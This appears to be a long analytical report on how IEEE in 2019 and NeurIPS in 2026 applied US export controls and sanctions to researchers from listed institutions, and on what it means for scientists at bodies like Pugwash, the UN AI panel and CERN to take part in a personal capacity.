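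In its replacement statement of 2 June, IEEE (2019) introduced the term "LP Employee" (LP stands for "listed person") for anyone whom a listed party employs or directly funds. A doctoral student on a Huawei scholarship at an unlisted university would probably be an LP Employee, even if she had never worked for Huawei. BIS generally exempts even students at listed universities, so IEEE's category included people whom the Entity List does not obviously cover.

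IEEE didn't explain how direct the funding had to be. If Huawei pays a university for a research project and the university pays the professor who runs it, the professor could argue that Huawei funds her only indirectly. The May wording, "otherwise sponsored", would have made that argument harder to make.

In its FAQs, IEEE had to turn this category into answers that volunteer committee chairs could use. It set four tests in the 24 May version.

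A Huawei employee could take part in technical discussions at an open meeting. IEEE called a meeting open if its fees were reasonably related to its costs, the organisers intended all interested and technically qualified people to be able to attend, and attendees could take notes. A group could have membership criteria and still be open. The note-taking condition was no longer in the EAR by then, but it makes sense because people who can't take notes will struggle to pass on what they heard to the public.

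At a closed meeting, Huawei employees could discuss budgets and elections but not technology. If an agenda mixed the two, the chair could exclude them from the whole meeting rather than send them out and call them back. In response to a question in the FAQs about why it excluded them from closed leadership sessions, which were very unlikely to touch on controlled information, IEEE said it could not "categorically say that such discussions do not happen".

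In what IEEE calls individual-based activities, people take part and vote on their own behalf, but in entity-based activities, which are part of its standards work, the members are companies and people take part as their representatives.

IEEE counted employees of a Huawei-owned company that wasn't on the Entity List as Huawei employees in entity-based activities, but not in individual-based ones. In entity-based activities, Huawei could take over the company's membership and decide how its employees voted.

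The engineer could hear the same technical information in either kind of group, so this rule does little to prevent leaks. It makes more sense as a rule about whose decisions a vote represents. It also didn't help Huawei's direct employees, who still worked for a listed party even in a group where everyone votes as an individual.

An independent consultant with a listed client could attend a closed technical discussion as long as the client was not funding his participation, his contract did not require him to disclose what he heard, and he did not pass it on. This was the only test that depended on what would happen to the information afterwards. Nobody offered the same terms to Huawei engineers who were willing to promise confidentiality.

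### What the June texts changed

With the reversal, IEEE (2019) issued new FAQs on 2 June that superseded the May set. Its staff emailed the new statement and FAQs together (Ringle, 2019, *Participation in IEEE activities by Participants on the BIS Entity List*). The table compares the two rounds of guidance for a Huawei employee and, in one row, for a consultant.

| Activity | 22 and 24 May | 2 June |
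|---|---|---|
| Reviewing or editing a manuscript before acceptance | No; another volunteer must take in submissions | Yes |
| Receiving technical comments on one's own paper | Only after acceptance | Yes, as part of normal peer review |
| Submitting papers and speaking at open conferences | Yes | Yes |
| Closed meetings on business and governance | Yes, but the chair may exclude him if the agenda is mixed | Yes, now including strategic planning; the chair's discretion is gone |
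| Closed technical discussions | No | No, according to the FAQs; the statement is silent |
| Gifts and merchandise from IEEE | No gifts made in or sent from the US; no merchandise shipped from there | Yes, in person at IEEE events or shipped to a home address |
| Travel and hotel costs | IEEE may pay | IEEE may pay, including food and drink |
| Closed technical discussions, for a consultant with a listed client | Yes, on three conditions | No specific rule |
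| Private conversations | Ask your own lawyer | Ask your own lawyer |

In May 2019, IEEE could pay for a Huawei engineer's flight and hotel for a conference but could not give him a coffee mug, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control items, not money. The restriction also depended on IEEE treating anything given to an engineer as given to Huawei. In June, IEEE began to distinguish the two by delivery address, so an engineer could order a mug to his home.

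The revision left the consultant worse off. IEEE removed the question about him without replacing it, and a consultant who earns his living from a listed client might well count as "directly funded" by that client. If he does, the remaining ban on closed technical discussions applies to him, and his promise not to pass anything on no longer helps.

The ban on closed technical discussions is easy to miss because IEEE announced the reversal in broader terms than it wrote the rules. IEEE said in its news statement that all members, regardless of employer, could take part in all of its activities, according to South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* (2019). Under the FAQs of the same day, LP Employees still could not participate in closed technical discussions. Moura was more careful in his email to members, *A message from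 the IEEE President* (2019), which referred to IEEE's "open and public activities".

After the reversal, Thompson, a veteran of the IEEE committee behind the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards, complained to IEEE staff in *Huawei issue* that they still had to fix the rules for standards discussions and governance. He pointed out that 3GPP, the rival body that writes mobile network standards, was pushing back against the restrictions.

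IEEE therefore reversed itself only on publishing. The June guidance is much less generous for invitation-only workshops, which would not count as open meetings under IEEE's test, so a guest from a listed employer would have to leave before the technical sessions. In both May and June, IEEE left questions about conversations over dinner to each participant's own lawyer.

### Why a manuscript looked riskier than a published paper

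Huawei can download a published article like anyone else, so IEEE gives the company no special access by sending it one. A manuscript under review is confidential, and reviewers read it long before the public does. TechCentral's *US war with Huawei moves to a dangerous new arena* (2019) gave this early access as the reason the ban mattered. If the journal rejects the paper, its authors may never publish it, and the reviewer will have learned something the public never sees.

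Moura later said this was IEEE's only real concern. In his column in The Institute (2019), IEEE's member magazine, he described the legal risk as the transfer of confidential manuscripts to "a small number of Huawei employees".

The EAR's rule on published information already covered manuscripts that authors submit to a journal's editors and reviewers for publication, with no exception for reviewers at listed companies. Coverage depends on the intention at submission, so a later rejection should not turn the paper back into controlled technology.

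The rule was already in force when IEEE wrote its rules. The same text appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), and the eCFR amendment history lists no changes to it between September 2016 and January 2020.

In its May statement, IEEE justified letting Huawei employees speak at conferences by quoting the clause on sending material to "organizers of open conferences or other open gatherings". The clause on editors and reviewers is two items higher in the same list, so IEEE's lawyers had evidently read the relevant paragraph.

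Another American body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), read the regulation differently at the time. It writes many of the internet's technical standards and also had Huawei engineers among its participants, and BIS had named it in the temporary licence too. After taking advice from counsel, its legal arm, IETF LLC, announced on 30 May in *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (2019) that it saw no need to change anything. It reasoned that the EAR generally do not apply to material submitted to a process meant to end in open publication. The IETF had an easier case because it works in public and does not depend on confidential reviews, but the rule it relied on is the one that mentions reviewers.

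A lawyer still had reason to hesitate. BIS had just issued a licence for 5G standards work and named IEEE in it, and a licence suggests that the work would otherwise be forbidden. If BIS thought public standards meetings needed permission, confidential peer review might need it too.

Reviewers' comments are also harder to fit under the rule than the manuscript is. An author submits a paper for publication, but a reviewer usually writes only for the author and the editor. If a reviewer from an American chip company explains to a Huawei author how to fix a flawed circuit design, he may be giving her technology that nobody means to publish. IEEE seems to have seen this problem, since its May statement held back "substantive technical comments" until after acceptance. Under a literal reading of that statement, a Huawei author could submit a paper but could not find out in any detail what the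 reviewers thought was wrong with it. The email to editors and the protests were about Huawei's reviewers, and IEEE's legal case for barring them was weaker.

### What the Commerce Department told IEEE

Moura wrote in September that IEEE received the government's answer on 31 May. In its news statement of 2 June, IEEE (2019) said Huawei employees could review and edit because the Commerce Department had clarified how the export restrictions applied to IEEE's "publication activities". According to the June FAQs, the legal ground was that reviewing and editing "fit within the published information exemption in the EAR".

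Neither IEEE nor the department appears to have published the clarification. IEEE did not say who gave it, whether it came by letter, email or phone, or whether it had conditions, and never described it as a formal advisory opinion. It is therefore unclear whether BIS considered the comments to Huawei authors.

BIS was more open about standards work than about peer review. Its advisory opinion on standards was public from 19 August 2019 until the agency rescinded it on 18 June 2020, according to the notice at the old web address, so other standards bodies could read it during that time. A journal publisher with a reviewer at a listed company had only IEEE's summary of what the department had said about peer review, and would have had to rely on the regulation or ask the department directly.

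### Legal advice or Chinese pressure?

IEEE has always explained the reversal in legal terms. Moura told members in June that the society had wanted to protect its volunteers and had asked the government what the rules meant. In September he wrote that IEEE had acted "purely to protect our members and the institute from legal risk", and apologised for any miscommunication. He also rejected claims on social media that IEEE had banned Huawei's employees altogether, which is fair, since they had kept most of their membership rights.

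Details in the June texts support him. IEEE relaxed its rules on gifts and merchandise, which the Chinese societies had not protested, and rewrote the guidance to distinguish Huawei from its employees. It also kept the ban on closed technical discussions. These choices are easier to explain if a lawyer had reread the regulation than if IEEE only wanted to calm its Chinese members.

The argument that pressure caused the reversal rests mainly on timing. IEEE did not mention any request for clarification in its statement of 22 May or its FAQs of 24 May. According to the email to editors, the restriction would last until the sanctions ended, which could have meant years. On 29 May, after the screenshots had spread, IEEE first said publicly that clarification might change its position. Moura later said that IEEE had asked volunteers to hold back "temporarily" while it sought an answer. That is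 hard to reconcile with the email, although IEEE may have been talking to the department privately all along.

By 31 May IEEE had lost well-known editors, a sister society had suspended cooperation with part of IEEE, and IEEE's president-elect had disowned the decision. Moura acknowledged in his June email that many members had been apprehensive about the guidance and thanked them for their feedback. The South China Morning Post reported that the reinstatement came after "a strong backlash from Chinese scientists". But if Moura's date is right, the joint letter from ten societies can't have prompted the clarification, because they issued it two days after IEEE had its answer.

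The two explanations are compatible. The regulation did not change between 22 May and 2 June, so IEEE could have reached its June position on the first day by reading the clause on reviewers. But the leak of its email changed the risks. Before the leak, an overcautious rule meant losing a few reviewers, while one that was too lax could have led to a criminal case. Afterward, caution threatened IEEE's standing in China. The protests are probably why IEEE got an answer from the Commerce Department so quickly, and that answer made it feel safe enough to reverse the rule. The department has not given its own account, so outsiders cannot tell how much the protests influenced it.

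IEEE had imposed a similar restriction in the early 2000s, when it stopped editing papers from countries under US embargo, such as Iran. In April 2004 OFAC told IEEE that its peer review and editing needed no licence. IEEE's lawyers probably restrict first and ask afterwards, which protects the society from prosecution but leaves the excluded members to suffer from the delay. This reading is likelier than Zhidongxi's view that the Huawei ban was an old trick from 15 years earlier.

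IEEE seems to have still been revising its guidance on listed employers more than three years after the dispute. A shared folder contains versions of the statement, the FAQs and the separate standards guidance with the date 9 January 2023 in their file names (IEEE (2023)). NeurIPS also faced a boycott threat in 2026, when it tied paper submissions to sanctions.

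## What happened when NeurIPS tied paper submissions to sanctions in 2026?

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the main places where AI researchers publish. In 2025 its main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). On 23 March 2026 the California foundation that runs the conference announced in a handbook that it could no longer take papers from "sanctioned institutions". Four days later the foundation apologised and rewrote the rule.

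*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an article on a personal blog, reproduces the original clause, in which the foundation said that US law required it to comply with "U.S. sanctions and trade restrictions". It said it therefore could not provide "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions", and would not accept or publish submissions from those institutions.

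NeurIPS had never explicitly tied submissions to sanctions before, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Its earlier restrictions covered only parties on the SDN list, Baptista reported for Reuters.

### A search tool that covered too much

The clause linked to OFAC's Sanctions List Search without specifying which institutions counted as sanctioned. Anyone can use this web page to search for a name on the SDN list and OFAC's milder lists, including its list of Chinese military-industrial companies.

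An author at Huawei or the chipmaker SMIC who searched for her employer's name would have found a match and reasonably concluded that she could not submit. The Wire China also reports matches for the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The listing behind these matches restricts only trading in the companies' securities, not peer review.

Huawei had also sponsored the conference in earlier years, according to Reuters. If Huawei had been on the SDN list, the foundation could not have taken its money either.

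Some press reports also confused the lists. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's report put Huawei, SenseTime and SMIC on the SDN list. If that had been right, the later correction would not have affected them. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* described the linked database as including the Entity List, but The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* identifies it as OFAC's tool, which does not search the Commerce Department's Entity List. An author at Beihang University who searched it would probably have found no match, but might still have hesitated because the clause mentioned "trade restrictions", which include the Entity List.

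### Four days in March

The China Computer Federation (CCF), which had suspended cooperation with part of IEEE in 2019, responded on 25 March. It accused NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange and called on all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to the conference and providing it with academic services (statement quoted in 詹, 2026, *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*). The CCF said it would remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences and journals if NeurIPS did not promptly correct its mistake.

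On 26 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, joined the critics, accusing NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). NeurIPS was still defending the rule. WIRED reported that in its first statement NeurIPS said the issue was "about legal requirements that apply to the NeurIPS Foundation" and that it was seeking legal advice. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* dates that statement to 26 March as well.

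Volunteers had begun to pull out by then. At least six scholars said publicly that they had declined to serve as area chairs, the senior volunteers who oversee reviewers. One of them, Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, had served every year since 2020. He asked the organisers to explain why theirs was "the only major ML venue adopting such a policy". Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review any papers, although neither her employer nor her citizenship put her at risk, according to The Transmitter.

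Most of these people were declining invitations rather than resigning from posts. Six is also a small number for a conference that had more than 1,600 area chairs and 20,000 reviewers in 2025, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. The CCF's call was more dangerous to NeurIPS because it addressed everyone in Chinese computer science. A conference can accept fewer papers if submissions fall, but if it loses reviewers while submissions hold steady, each remaining reviewer has more papers to read.

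The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) followed its criticism with a policy on 27 March, set out in its *Statement* (2026). It stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the funds to Chinese conferences and to international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". It also stopped recognising NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements", the selected works that applicants for CAST-funded projects submit as evidence of their record.

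CAST allowed an exception to the second measure. It would still credit a paper's academic influence if the relevant Chinese national society had evaluated it fairly. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* says that the loss of recognition directly affects tenure reviews and institutional rankings. But CAST's text covers only its own projects, although universities may have followed its example.

The funding ban affected many more people than the clause that prompted it did. A mathematician whose university was not on any American list could have submitted to NeurIPS throughout those four days, but after 27 March she couldn't get a CAST grant to present her paper there.

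NeurIPS published its apology on the same Friday, soon after CAST's announcement according to Baptista.

### Legal error or Chinese pressure?

NeurIPS (2026) blamed the episode on a "miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and our legal team". By this account, the handbook linked to a government tool that covered far more than the foundation had to enforce, and nobody had intended to go beyond the law.

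That explains the link better than it explains the text. The phrase "sanctioned institutions" was too broad even without a link, and the foundation had presented the rule as a legal requirement only a day earlier. Someone had also decided to add a sanctions clause to the handbook for the first time. Still, a lawyer trying to spell out the existing SDN practice could have written this text through carelessness alone, and an organisation that set out to exclude Huawei probably wouldn't have given up in four days.

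The boycott probably explains the speed. Roughly half of the papers at NeurIPS 2025 had authors with a Chinese academic background, many of whom work abroad, according to an analysis by The Economist cited in WIRED. Tsinghua University appeared on 390 papers, more than any other institution. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* estimates that all mainland institutions together accounted for 12 to 15 percent of accepted papers. That looks low, since Tsinghua's 390 papers alone would be about 7 percent of the main track, and The Wire China cites a count in which China overtook the United States in 2025.

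The policy also drew criticism outside China. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, told The Transmitter that the original wording would have been "pointless and self-destructive". In its apology, NeurIPS said the organising committee, the volunteers who run the year's conference, had been "particularly saddened to learn of" the miscommunication. The committee had apparently not helped draft the clause, although its members had to recruit the area chairs who were now refusing.

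### What NeurIPS changed in the clause

The current text is on a web page of its own, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*. The table compares it with the original.

| | 23 March 2026 | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions covered | "Sanctioned institutions", with a link to OFAC's general search tool | Those on the SDN list |
| Prohibited services | Peer review, editing and publishing | The same three |
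| People covered | "Individuals representing sanctioned institutions" | SDNs, and anyone NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN" |
| Parties on OFAC's milder lists | Not distinguished from the rest | NeurIPS will consider their papers |
| Place of the text | In the handbook | On a separate page that the handbook links to |

NeurIPS drastically cut the number of restricted institutions, and Huawei's engineers can submit again. But the restriction now covers any author "affiliated with" an institution on the SDN list, not only those who represent one. Hardly anyone seems to have objected, presumably because few NeurIPS authors work for such institutions.

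The new text also has mistakes. It places OFAC, a Treasury agency, in the State Department. NeurIPS obviously means to welcome everyone who is not an SDN, but the text says it will consider submissions from those whom the department "has categorized as 'Non-SDN'". OFAC uses "Non-SDN" in the names of its milder lists, so Huawei falls into a Non-SDN category. Most universities in the world fall into no category, and a literal reader could wonder whether they qualify.

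The handbook does not state the rule. In the April edition, NeurIPS (2026) reduced the section on institutional eligibility to one line, which refers readers to the "U.S. State Department Guidelines", and the November edition has the same line (NeurIPS (2026)). A 13 April printout of the April edition shows that the link leads to a page on the conference's own website (NeurIPS (2026)), so authors could easily mistake the foundation's reading of the law for the government's.

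The wording has probably not changed since the reversal. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, dated 28 March, quotes the sentence about "Non-SDN" parties in almost the same words, and a 7 September copy of the page matches the current one (NeurIPS).

### Does an author represent her employer?

An author who lists Huawei as her affiliation is normally just telling readers where she works. She does not speak for the company, and it is not responsible for errors in her paper. If NeurIPS had used "representing" to mean speaking for an institution, its clause would have covered almost nobody who submits papers.

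The rest of the clause rules out that reading. NeurIPS refused submissions "from these institutions", but authors submit the papers. The refusal could only have an effect if an employee's paper counted as a paper from her employer.

This is easier to defend for a company than for a university, but the clause treated both the same way. A company may choose the research topic, own the results, decide whether its engineers can publish and then advertise the acceptance. A professor usually picks her own problem and submits the paper without asking permission.

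A scientist employed by a barred institution also could not submit as a private individual by leaving out her employer. NeurIPS requires everyone to list their current affiliations in OpenReview, the online submission system, and says this includes part-time work such as consulting for 20 percent of one's time. It can reject a paper without review if an author's profile is out of date. The requirement is meant to keep reviewers away from their colleagues' papers, but it also gives the foundation the information it needs to enforce a sanctions rule.

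Suppose three researchers in Toronto had written a paper with one engineer at Huawei. The original clause didn't say whether her name would disqualify the paper, and The Wire China understood it to bar collaborators as well. NeurIPS does not allow authors to be added or removed after the deadline, so the other three could not have solved the problem by dropping her then.

The same questions remain for the SDN list. NeurIPS now refuses a paper from a lecturer at Malek Ashtar University of Technology, although OFAC does not treat her as blocked merely for working there. The foundation doesn't say whether "affiliated" includes a doctoral student, a visiting professor or a doctor who teaches one day a week at a blocked medical university. The "reasonably believes" standard lets it act without proof, and the page mentions no appeal.

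The clause seems not to apply to former employees, since it uses the present tense, "is affiliated". The page also covers only submissions, so someone from Malek Ashtar who wanted to attend, or to review other people's papers, would have to ask whether they could.

### Is peer review a "service"?

Both versions of the clause depend on the claim that reviewing a paper is a service to its author. NeurIPS cites no statute, regulation or ruling to support that claim, and *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* says that no court has directly decided the question.

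There is some basis for calling peer review a service. Several experts read the author's paper, point out errors and respond when she replies. If she had hired a consultant to do this, most people would call it a service. OFAC interprets the exemption for informational materials as covering only finished works, and authors often revise their papers in response to reviews, so a paper under review may not qualify.

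On the other hand, reviewers work for the conference and help the chairs decide what to publish. NeurIPS rejected about three-quarters of main-track submissions in 2025. The manuscript is complete enough to judge when the author uploads it. NeurIPS does little editing in the usual sense, because authors prepare the PDF in a prescribed format.

In 2004, OFAC allowed IEEE to continue reviewing and copyediting papers from embargoed countries, according to The Transmitter. OFAC still thought that substantially rewriting a paper, or co-writing it with a sanctioned party, could be a prohibited service, according to Caixin's summary. NeurIPS reviewers don't ordinarily do either.

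But the 2004 decision dealt with authors who lived in embargoed countries, while the NeurIPS clause deals with institutions that OFAC has blocked by name, which OFAC could treat more strictly. OFAC's 2024 settlement over sanctioned speakers in Beirut offers limited help. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* describes the concession in that settlement as narrow and subject to conditions, including that no money changes hands and nobody provides technical assistance. A reviewer who explains how to repair a faulty training algorithm comes close to providing it.

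The foundation could have separated the three activities it listed. Publishing a finished paper is the easiest to defend as an exchange of information, while detailed technical comments carry the most risk. Splitting them would be awkward, since a conference can't select papers without reviews and authors want to know why their papers were rejected. The foundation could also ask OFAC for an exemption or waiver. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should have said whether it had sought one, even if only to report that it "tried and failed". Neither the apology nor the new clause mentions a request.

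In 2019 IEEE could cite an answer from the Commerce Department, but NeurIPS has announced no equivalent from OFAC. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* describes the 2026 settlement as more fragile because it rests on the foundation's own judgement, which could change if OFAC became stricter.

### The comparison with ACM and IEEE

NeurIPS says its revised policy is "consistent with that of ACM [the Association for Computing Machinery] and IEEE", but quotes neither policy. All three operate under US law, so they can't ignore the SDN list. The comparison would be more informative if NeurIPS had said whether the other two also turn away authors who are merely affiliated with a blocked institution.

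IEEE's 2019 guidance on Huawei doesn't answer this, because it concerned the Entity List and never stopped Huawei's employees from submitting papers.

ACM would have at least as much to lose from a rule like the first NeurIPS clause. Corresponding authors based in China accounted for 40 percent of the 40,000 articles it published in 2025, its director, Scott Delman, told The Wire China.

### What followed by the end of November

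The Wire China reported in April that CAST still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers despite the apology, and CAST does not appear to have announced a change since. One researcher at a Chinese university said before the May deadline that he couldn't decide whether to submit, partly because his co-authors had different employers and priorities. A scientist who had served as an area chair said that many of his peers would stay away because a NeurIPS paper might look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. By then NeurIPS was willing to take their papers, so the obstacle for most of them was their own funders' disapproval.

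The same scientist said that CAST and other national bodies had also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making the conferences more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others".

The CCF does not seem to have carried out its threat. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, a list of conferences the CCF recommends, includes NeurIPS in the top rank and gives its May 2026 deadline. This is weak evidence, because the university maintains the page and may not have checked it against the CCF's catalogue.

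Some critics, including Roudi and Zador, favoured holding conferences such as NeurIPS outside the United States. Roudi has never attended NeurIPS, partly because US visas are so hard for an Iranian to get. The 2026 conference has its main site in Sydney, with satellites in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS (2026)). Some participants don't need a US visa if they go to Sydney, but OFAC's rules still apply because the foundation is American. To avoid those rules, the foundation itself would have to move, which some researchers proposed.

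NeurIPS does not appear to have published its 2026 submissions or acceptances by country, and attendance figures won't be available until after the conference opens on 6 December. The little public information available doesn't suggest a collapse. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before, though the conference's three sites may have attracted some of them. At the end of November, its home page still listed a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company.

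## What does it mean for a scientist to take part in a personal capacity?

A scientist who takes part in a personal capacity speaks for herself, so her words do not commit her employer or government. Hosts like the phrase because it lets them invite someone whose institution they would not want as a partner.

Suppose the Boston organiser's letter invites the Beihang professor "in a personal capacity". He accepts, and opens his talk by saying that the views are his own. His badge may still read "Beihang University", and Beihang may have approved the trip, paid for his flight and may expect a written report when he gets back. The other guests learn from his disclaimer whom he represents, but not what affiliation will appear next to his name, who is paying, who gave him permission to come or where the information will go afterwards. Scientific bodies have handled these five matters in very different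 ways.

The disclaimer doesn't change his legal position either, because BIS's licence requirement follows his employment.

### Whom he represents

The best-known rule comes from the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from rival countries have met since 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons and other threats. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a history on the Nobel Prize website, calls it a "basic rule" that people attend in their private capacity and never as representatives of governments or organisations. Pugwash (2026) kept the rule in the charter its council adopted that April. The organisation has no formal membership, so no university or national academy has a seat to fill with a delegate.

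Taking part in a personal capacity makes it easier for scientists to try out ideas. If a Beihang professor suggests that Chinese and American companies should warn each other within two days of a serious AI accident, he isn't making an offer on his government's behalf, and he can drop the idea informally. An official delegate would need instructions from his government before suggesting it.

But Pugwash participants need not be independent of their governments. Its charter includes "current and former policymakers" in its community. Pugwash's *List of Participants* (2002), for a conference in La Jolla, California, includes a serving diplomat from Pakistan's mission in Geneva. Under the rule he spoke only for himself, though he presumably still had to answer to his ministry for what he said. During the Cold War, critics similarly doubted that Soviet delegates could speak only for themselves.

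The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose 40 experts serve "in their personal capacity" for three years. They summarise existing research on AI's opportunities and risks, and their work excludes military AI.

The General Assembly still took the members' employers into account. It excluded employees of the UN system and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The cap on affiliation makes sense because colleagues tend to share assumptions and interests, even when they serve in a personal capacity and nobody has told them what to say.

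### What appears next to his name

Joint statements often print the signatories' employers with a note that the affiliations are "for identification only". The note means that the employers have not endorsed the text. The affiliations help readers distinguish each signatory from other people with the same name and judge whether the signatory knows the subject.

Organisers also print affiliations because a statement signed by professors at famous universities gets more attention. They benefit from the universities' names even though the note disclaims endorsement, so the note may not reassure a university that dislikes the statement.

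People can also state their affiliation without giving their names. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Six of them signed anonymously but identified themselves as current or former OpenAI employees. Their connection to OpenAI was the reason to listen to them, but they could not have represented the company, since they were complaining about firms like it.

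The UN has no visible rule on whether panel members must name their employers. Its *Panel Members* page identifies members who work at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It lists Andrei Neznamov as a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and chair of the country's national AI ethics commission. It describes Haitao Song of China as an expert who connects technical innovation with "high-level policy-making", but doesn't name an employer.

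*Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (Li, 2026) fills the gap by describing Song as a dean and linking him to Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. The university is on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list, so an American colleague who relied on the UN's page might miss a connection that affects her Pentagon grant. The university published a news item about his appointment, so it evidently didn't regard the appointment as a private matter.

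Neznamov's case is more striking because OFAC put Sberbank on the SDN list in April 2022. NeurIPS would refuse a paper from him under its current clause while the bank remains listed, although the UN has appointed him to assess AI research for the world's governments. US sanctions lists do not bind the UN, and OFAC generally authorises the UN's official business. A private workshop in Boston has no such authorisation, so the organiser couldn't rely on his UN seat to invite him.

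A host can't rely on nationality to determine where a scientist works. The UN lists Hoda Heidari under Iran, but she is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

### Who pays

If Beihang pays for the professor's flight to Boston, it may expect a say in what he does there. The organiser can avoid this by paying for the flight, but she then has to explain to her funders why their money went to someone from a university on the Entity List. Beihang pays his salary in either case.

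Pugwash accepts money from governments, foundations, its national groups and individual donors, and in-kind support from research institutions. Its charter requires it to accept all of this in ways that protect its independence. That leaves a lot to fundraisers' judgement, but a ban on government grants might leave Pugwash unable to pay for participants from poorer countries.

The UN General Assembly relies more on disclosure. It encourages states, companies and foundations to pay for travel from developing countries, and wants those contributions made public. Candidates for the panel must declare financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep the declaration up to date. Disclosure lets readers discount a Meta employee's view on open models, for example, but it doesn't make her less dependent on Meta.

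A scientist's funder may also insist on an affiliation that the host wants removed. In July 2022 the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics (IUPAP), a federation of physics bodies, decided that scientists could name IUPAP instead of their institute as their affiliation at conferences. It intended this option for Russians and Belarusians whom organisers might otherwise turn away. Dmitry Kazakov, a physicist in Dubna, near Moscow, reports in *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science*, a dossier by Albrecht, Ali and colleagues (2023), that some organisers banned Russian affiliations and accepted only IUPAP's or a blank space, while the Russian authorities who paid for the trip accepted neither.

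IUPAP also limited the affiliation to people who did not actively support war and were committed to democratic ways of settling conflicts. This replaced a test of where someone works with a test of what they believe or do. Many scientists would find that test fairer, but taking it in public may be dangerous in Russia, where people have gone to prison for criticising the war.

### Who gives permission

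Employees usually need their employer's permission to spend a week abroad during working hours, and many also need approval to speak publicly about their work. This is true of American AI companies and government laboratories as well as Chinese universities. Needing permission doesn't make a scientist her employer's representative, but an employer that can refuse it can influence who comes. If Beihang lets only its most reliable professors travel, the organiser will hear a narrow range of opinion, even though each professor can truthfully say he speaks for himself. Chinese scientists who do come may also be unable to speak freely.

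The organiser can reduce this influence by inviting a specific scientist by name and refusing substitutes. If she asks Beihang to "send someone", the university chooses its own representative, even if the badge lists that person as an individual.

Governments had a formal role in choosing the UN panel. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to run an open call and give "due consideration" to member states' nominees, and then appointed the members itself. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The UN reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments in February 2026. According to the Inquirer, an American delegate objected to the "nontransparent way" the panel was chosen and said that Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian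 regimes might influence. Washington evidently did not think that having members serve in a personal capacity resolved these concerns.

Officials can also withdraw permission informally. After the invasion of Ukraine, Russian officials pressured some physicists to cut the connections they had kept with Western laboratories, according to *Banished from CERN, Russian physicists regroup and look to China for collaboration!* (2025). A Western host can accept such a physicist as an individual but can't make the Russian government do the same.

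### Where the information goes

Pugwash holds most of its meetings off the record, but participants can report what was said when they return home, as long as they don't name the speaker. Pugwash would have little effect on policy if they couldn't do this. British Pugwash (2025) says that the meetings provide channels for passing information "to the highest levels of government".

Export control officers worry about the same channel. If an engineer in Boston explains an unpublished method to the Beihang professor, the professor will still know it when he returns to his laboratory, even if he said he came as an individual. A host could ask guests not to pass on what they hear, as IEEE asked some consultants in May 2019, but couldn't check whether they complied.

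The UN panel mostly avoids the problem because it assesses existing research and publishes its conclusions. A Sberbank employee who reads a public paper with the panel's 39 other members learns little he couldn't have learned in Moscow. He may still influence the wording of the report, so his interests matter more than his access to information. At a closed technical workshop, his access would matter more.

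### How CERN's experiments listed Russian authors

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had to decide what to do about authors' affiliations when hundreds of people already had a right to sign its papers. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked there before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Each paper from an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) names everyone in that experiment's collaboration, often more than a thousand people, with a number after each name that refers to the author's institute.

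The theoretical physicist John Ellis recalls in the dossier by Albrecht and colleagues that some of CERN's member states forbade their scientists to write papers with colleagues at Russian institutions. Ukrainian members also objected. According to ZN.UA's *False neutrality of Russian science*, CERN's leaders had by the end of the summer of 2022 offered them a choice between signing papers alongside Russian institutions that openly supported the war and not signing at all. The LHC experiments released no papers for several months, then released papers without author lists.

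A late proposal from the Ukrainians won the votes in early 2023, according to ZN.UA. Van Mechelen, in *Science4Peace in difficult times*, sets out what the experiments adopted:

- Authors at Russian and Belarusian institutes kept their names on the papers, with their ORCID identifiers (personal numbers that distinguish researchers from one another).
- Instead of the institute, the papers printed "Affiliated with an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN".
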